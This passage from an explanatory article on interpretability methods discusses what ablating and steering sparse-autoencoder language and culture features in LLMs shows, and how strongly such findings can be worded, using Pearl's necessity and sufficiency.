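| Japanese | 60.0 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 51.7 |
| Portuguese | 66.2 | 51.7 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Russian | 59.7 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 57.7 |
| Chinese | 63.9 | 53.0 | 63.7 | 59.2 |

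The large drops from suppressing the features in all layers mostly reflect general damage. Suppressing the Japanese features lowered English accuracy to 51.7%, the same as Japanese accuracy, while suppressing the French features didn't affect French. The method may be partly responsible, because it subtracts a fixed amount, a fifth of the feature's highest activation, at every token, including English tokens where a Japanese feature was never on. This is closer to steering the model away from the feature than to removing it. It's still odd that the perplexity of other languages changed so little.

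Suppressing language-specific features in layers 3–13 made little difference, and Andrylie and colleagues conclude that these features don't reliably affect task performance. But the two largest drops, 5.7 points for Portuguese and 4.8 for French, were both in the language whose features were suppressed. The French scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so that drop is about four answers. A small selective effect may exist, but this test is too small to show it.

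*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) distinguishes producing French from understanding it, two abilities that a loss score combines. Suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. Calling the feature "necessary for French" would therefore be wrong, because it was necessary for producing French but not for understanding it.

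Similarly, removing a UK feature might stop a model from giving British answers while leaving its knowledge of Britain in place. An experimenter can test for this by reversing the questions. Instead of asking what a host in Indonesia does with a wrapped present, they can describe a host who sets the present aside and ask which of four countries this fits best. If the model fails the original question but passes the reversed one, it has kept the association but can no longer use it to get from the country to the custom.

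### What steering adds

Steering tests sufficiency. Pearl's *probability of sufficiency* reverses the condition in PN. It is the probability that the answer would have been right with the feature on, given that the feature was off and the answer was wrong. For culture, the natural starting point is a question that doesn't name the country. The experimenter sets the UK features to the values they usually take on UK questions and checks whether the model now gives the British answer.

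If each country's features account for the whole benefit of naming that country, adding them should raise Llama's open-answer score on CultureLens from 43.7% to 58.2%, the score it reaches when the prompt names the country. A smaller gain would mean that naming the country also helps in some way that those features don't capture.

Testing for sufficiency is useful when redundant features can compensate for each other's removal. In the example where either feature was enough, removing $A$ had no effect, but adding $A$ when both features are off raises the lead from −1 to 3. From the two results together, the experimenter would learn that $A$ is sufficient and that something else was sufficient too.

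But a successful result doesn't show that the model normally works this way. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering direction as a means of control that may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the intact model doesn't use. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), adding features for a language to Gemma-3-12B raised validation accuracy on XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday cause and effect. The average gain was 13.9 points at layer 6 and 13.4 points at layer 47, the last layer. Because no layer follows layer 47, the gain there must come from shifting the output directly. The similar gain at layer 6 could come from better reasoning or from the same kind of shift.

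Strong steering also damages the text. When Andrylie and colleagues turned up language features, Llama-3.2-1B wrote in the intended language more often, but more of its output was incoherent. One German sentence starts with "In der Badezimmer", with the wrong gender for the noun. Setting a feature to its natural value, rather than the strength that gives the best score, keeps the sufficiency test closer to an ordinary run.

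### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They don't conclude that the findings were wrong, since verbs like "encodes" may just be convention in the field. In an ablation study, the words most likely to overstate the evidence are "selectively", "uses" and "necessary". The wordings below run from weaker to stronger, and each requires its own evidence plus the evidence for those above it.

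| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "Removing these features lowers this score" | Scores before and after on questions that played no part in the selection, with error bars, the layer, the SAE and the replacement value |
| "Removing them lowers it more than removing comparable features" | Many random draws, matched for layer, activity and size of change |
| "Removing them selectively harms questions about the UK" | The same questions about other countries, matched non-cultural tasks, and a test of selectivity itself |
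| "The model uses these features to adapt its answers to the UK" | Losses mainly where naming the country had helped, wrong answers that match the no-country answers, and swaps that produce the predicted answer |
| "These features are necessary for these questions under this ablation" | A rerun of each question, a high PN on the answers that depend on the country, and the same result with a no-country or optimal replacement |
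| "These features are necessary for answering questions about British everyday life" | The same result with other benchmarks, open answers, reversed questions and other wordings |
| "These are the features that the model needs for British culture" | All of this for norms and values as well as knowledge, and a search that rules out other sets of features |

When features are redundant, removing a group of them together can show that the model uses the group, even if no single feature passes the test when removed alone. The claim about use should then name the group.

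"Necessary" also sounds like all or nothing, but PN is a share. In the earlier split of 1,000 questions, the model answered 120 correctly only when the prompt named the country. If removing the UK features makes 90 of those answers wrong, and removing matched random features makes 10 wrong, a precise claim would be that the model needed the UK features for 75% of the answers that depended on the country, compared with 8% for the random features. Reporting these percentages, instead of just calling the features "necessary", lets readers compare the result with another study's.
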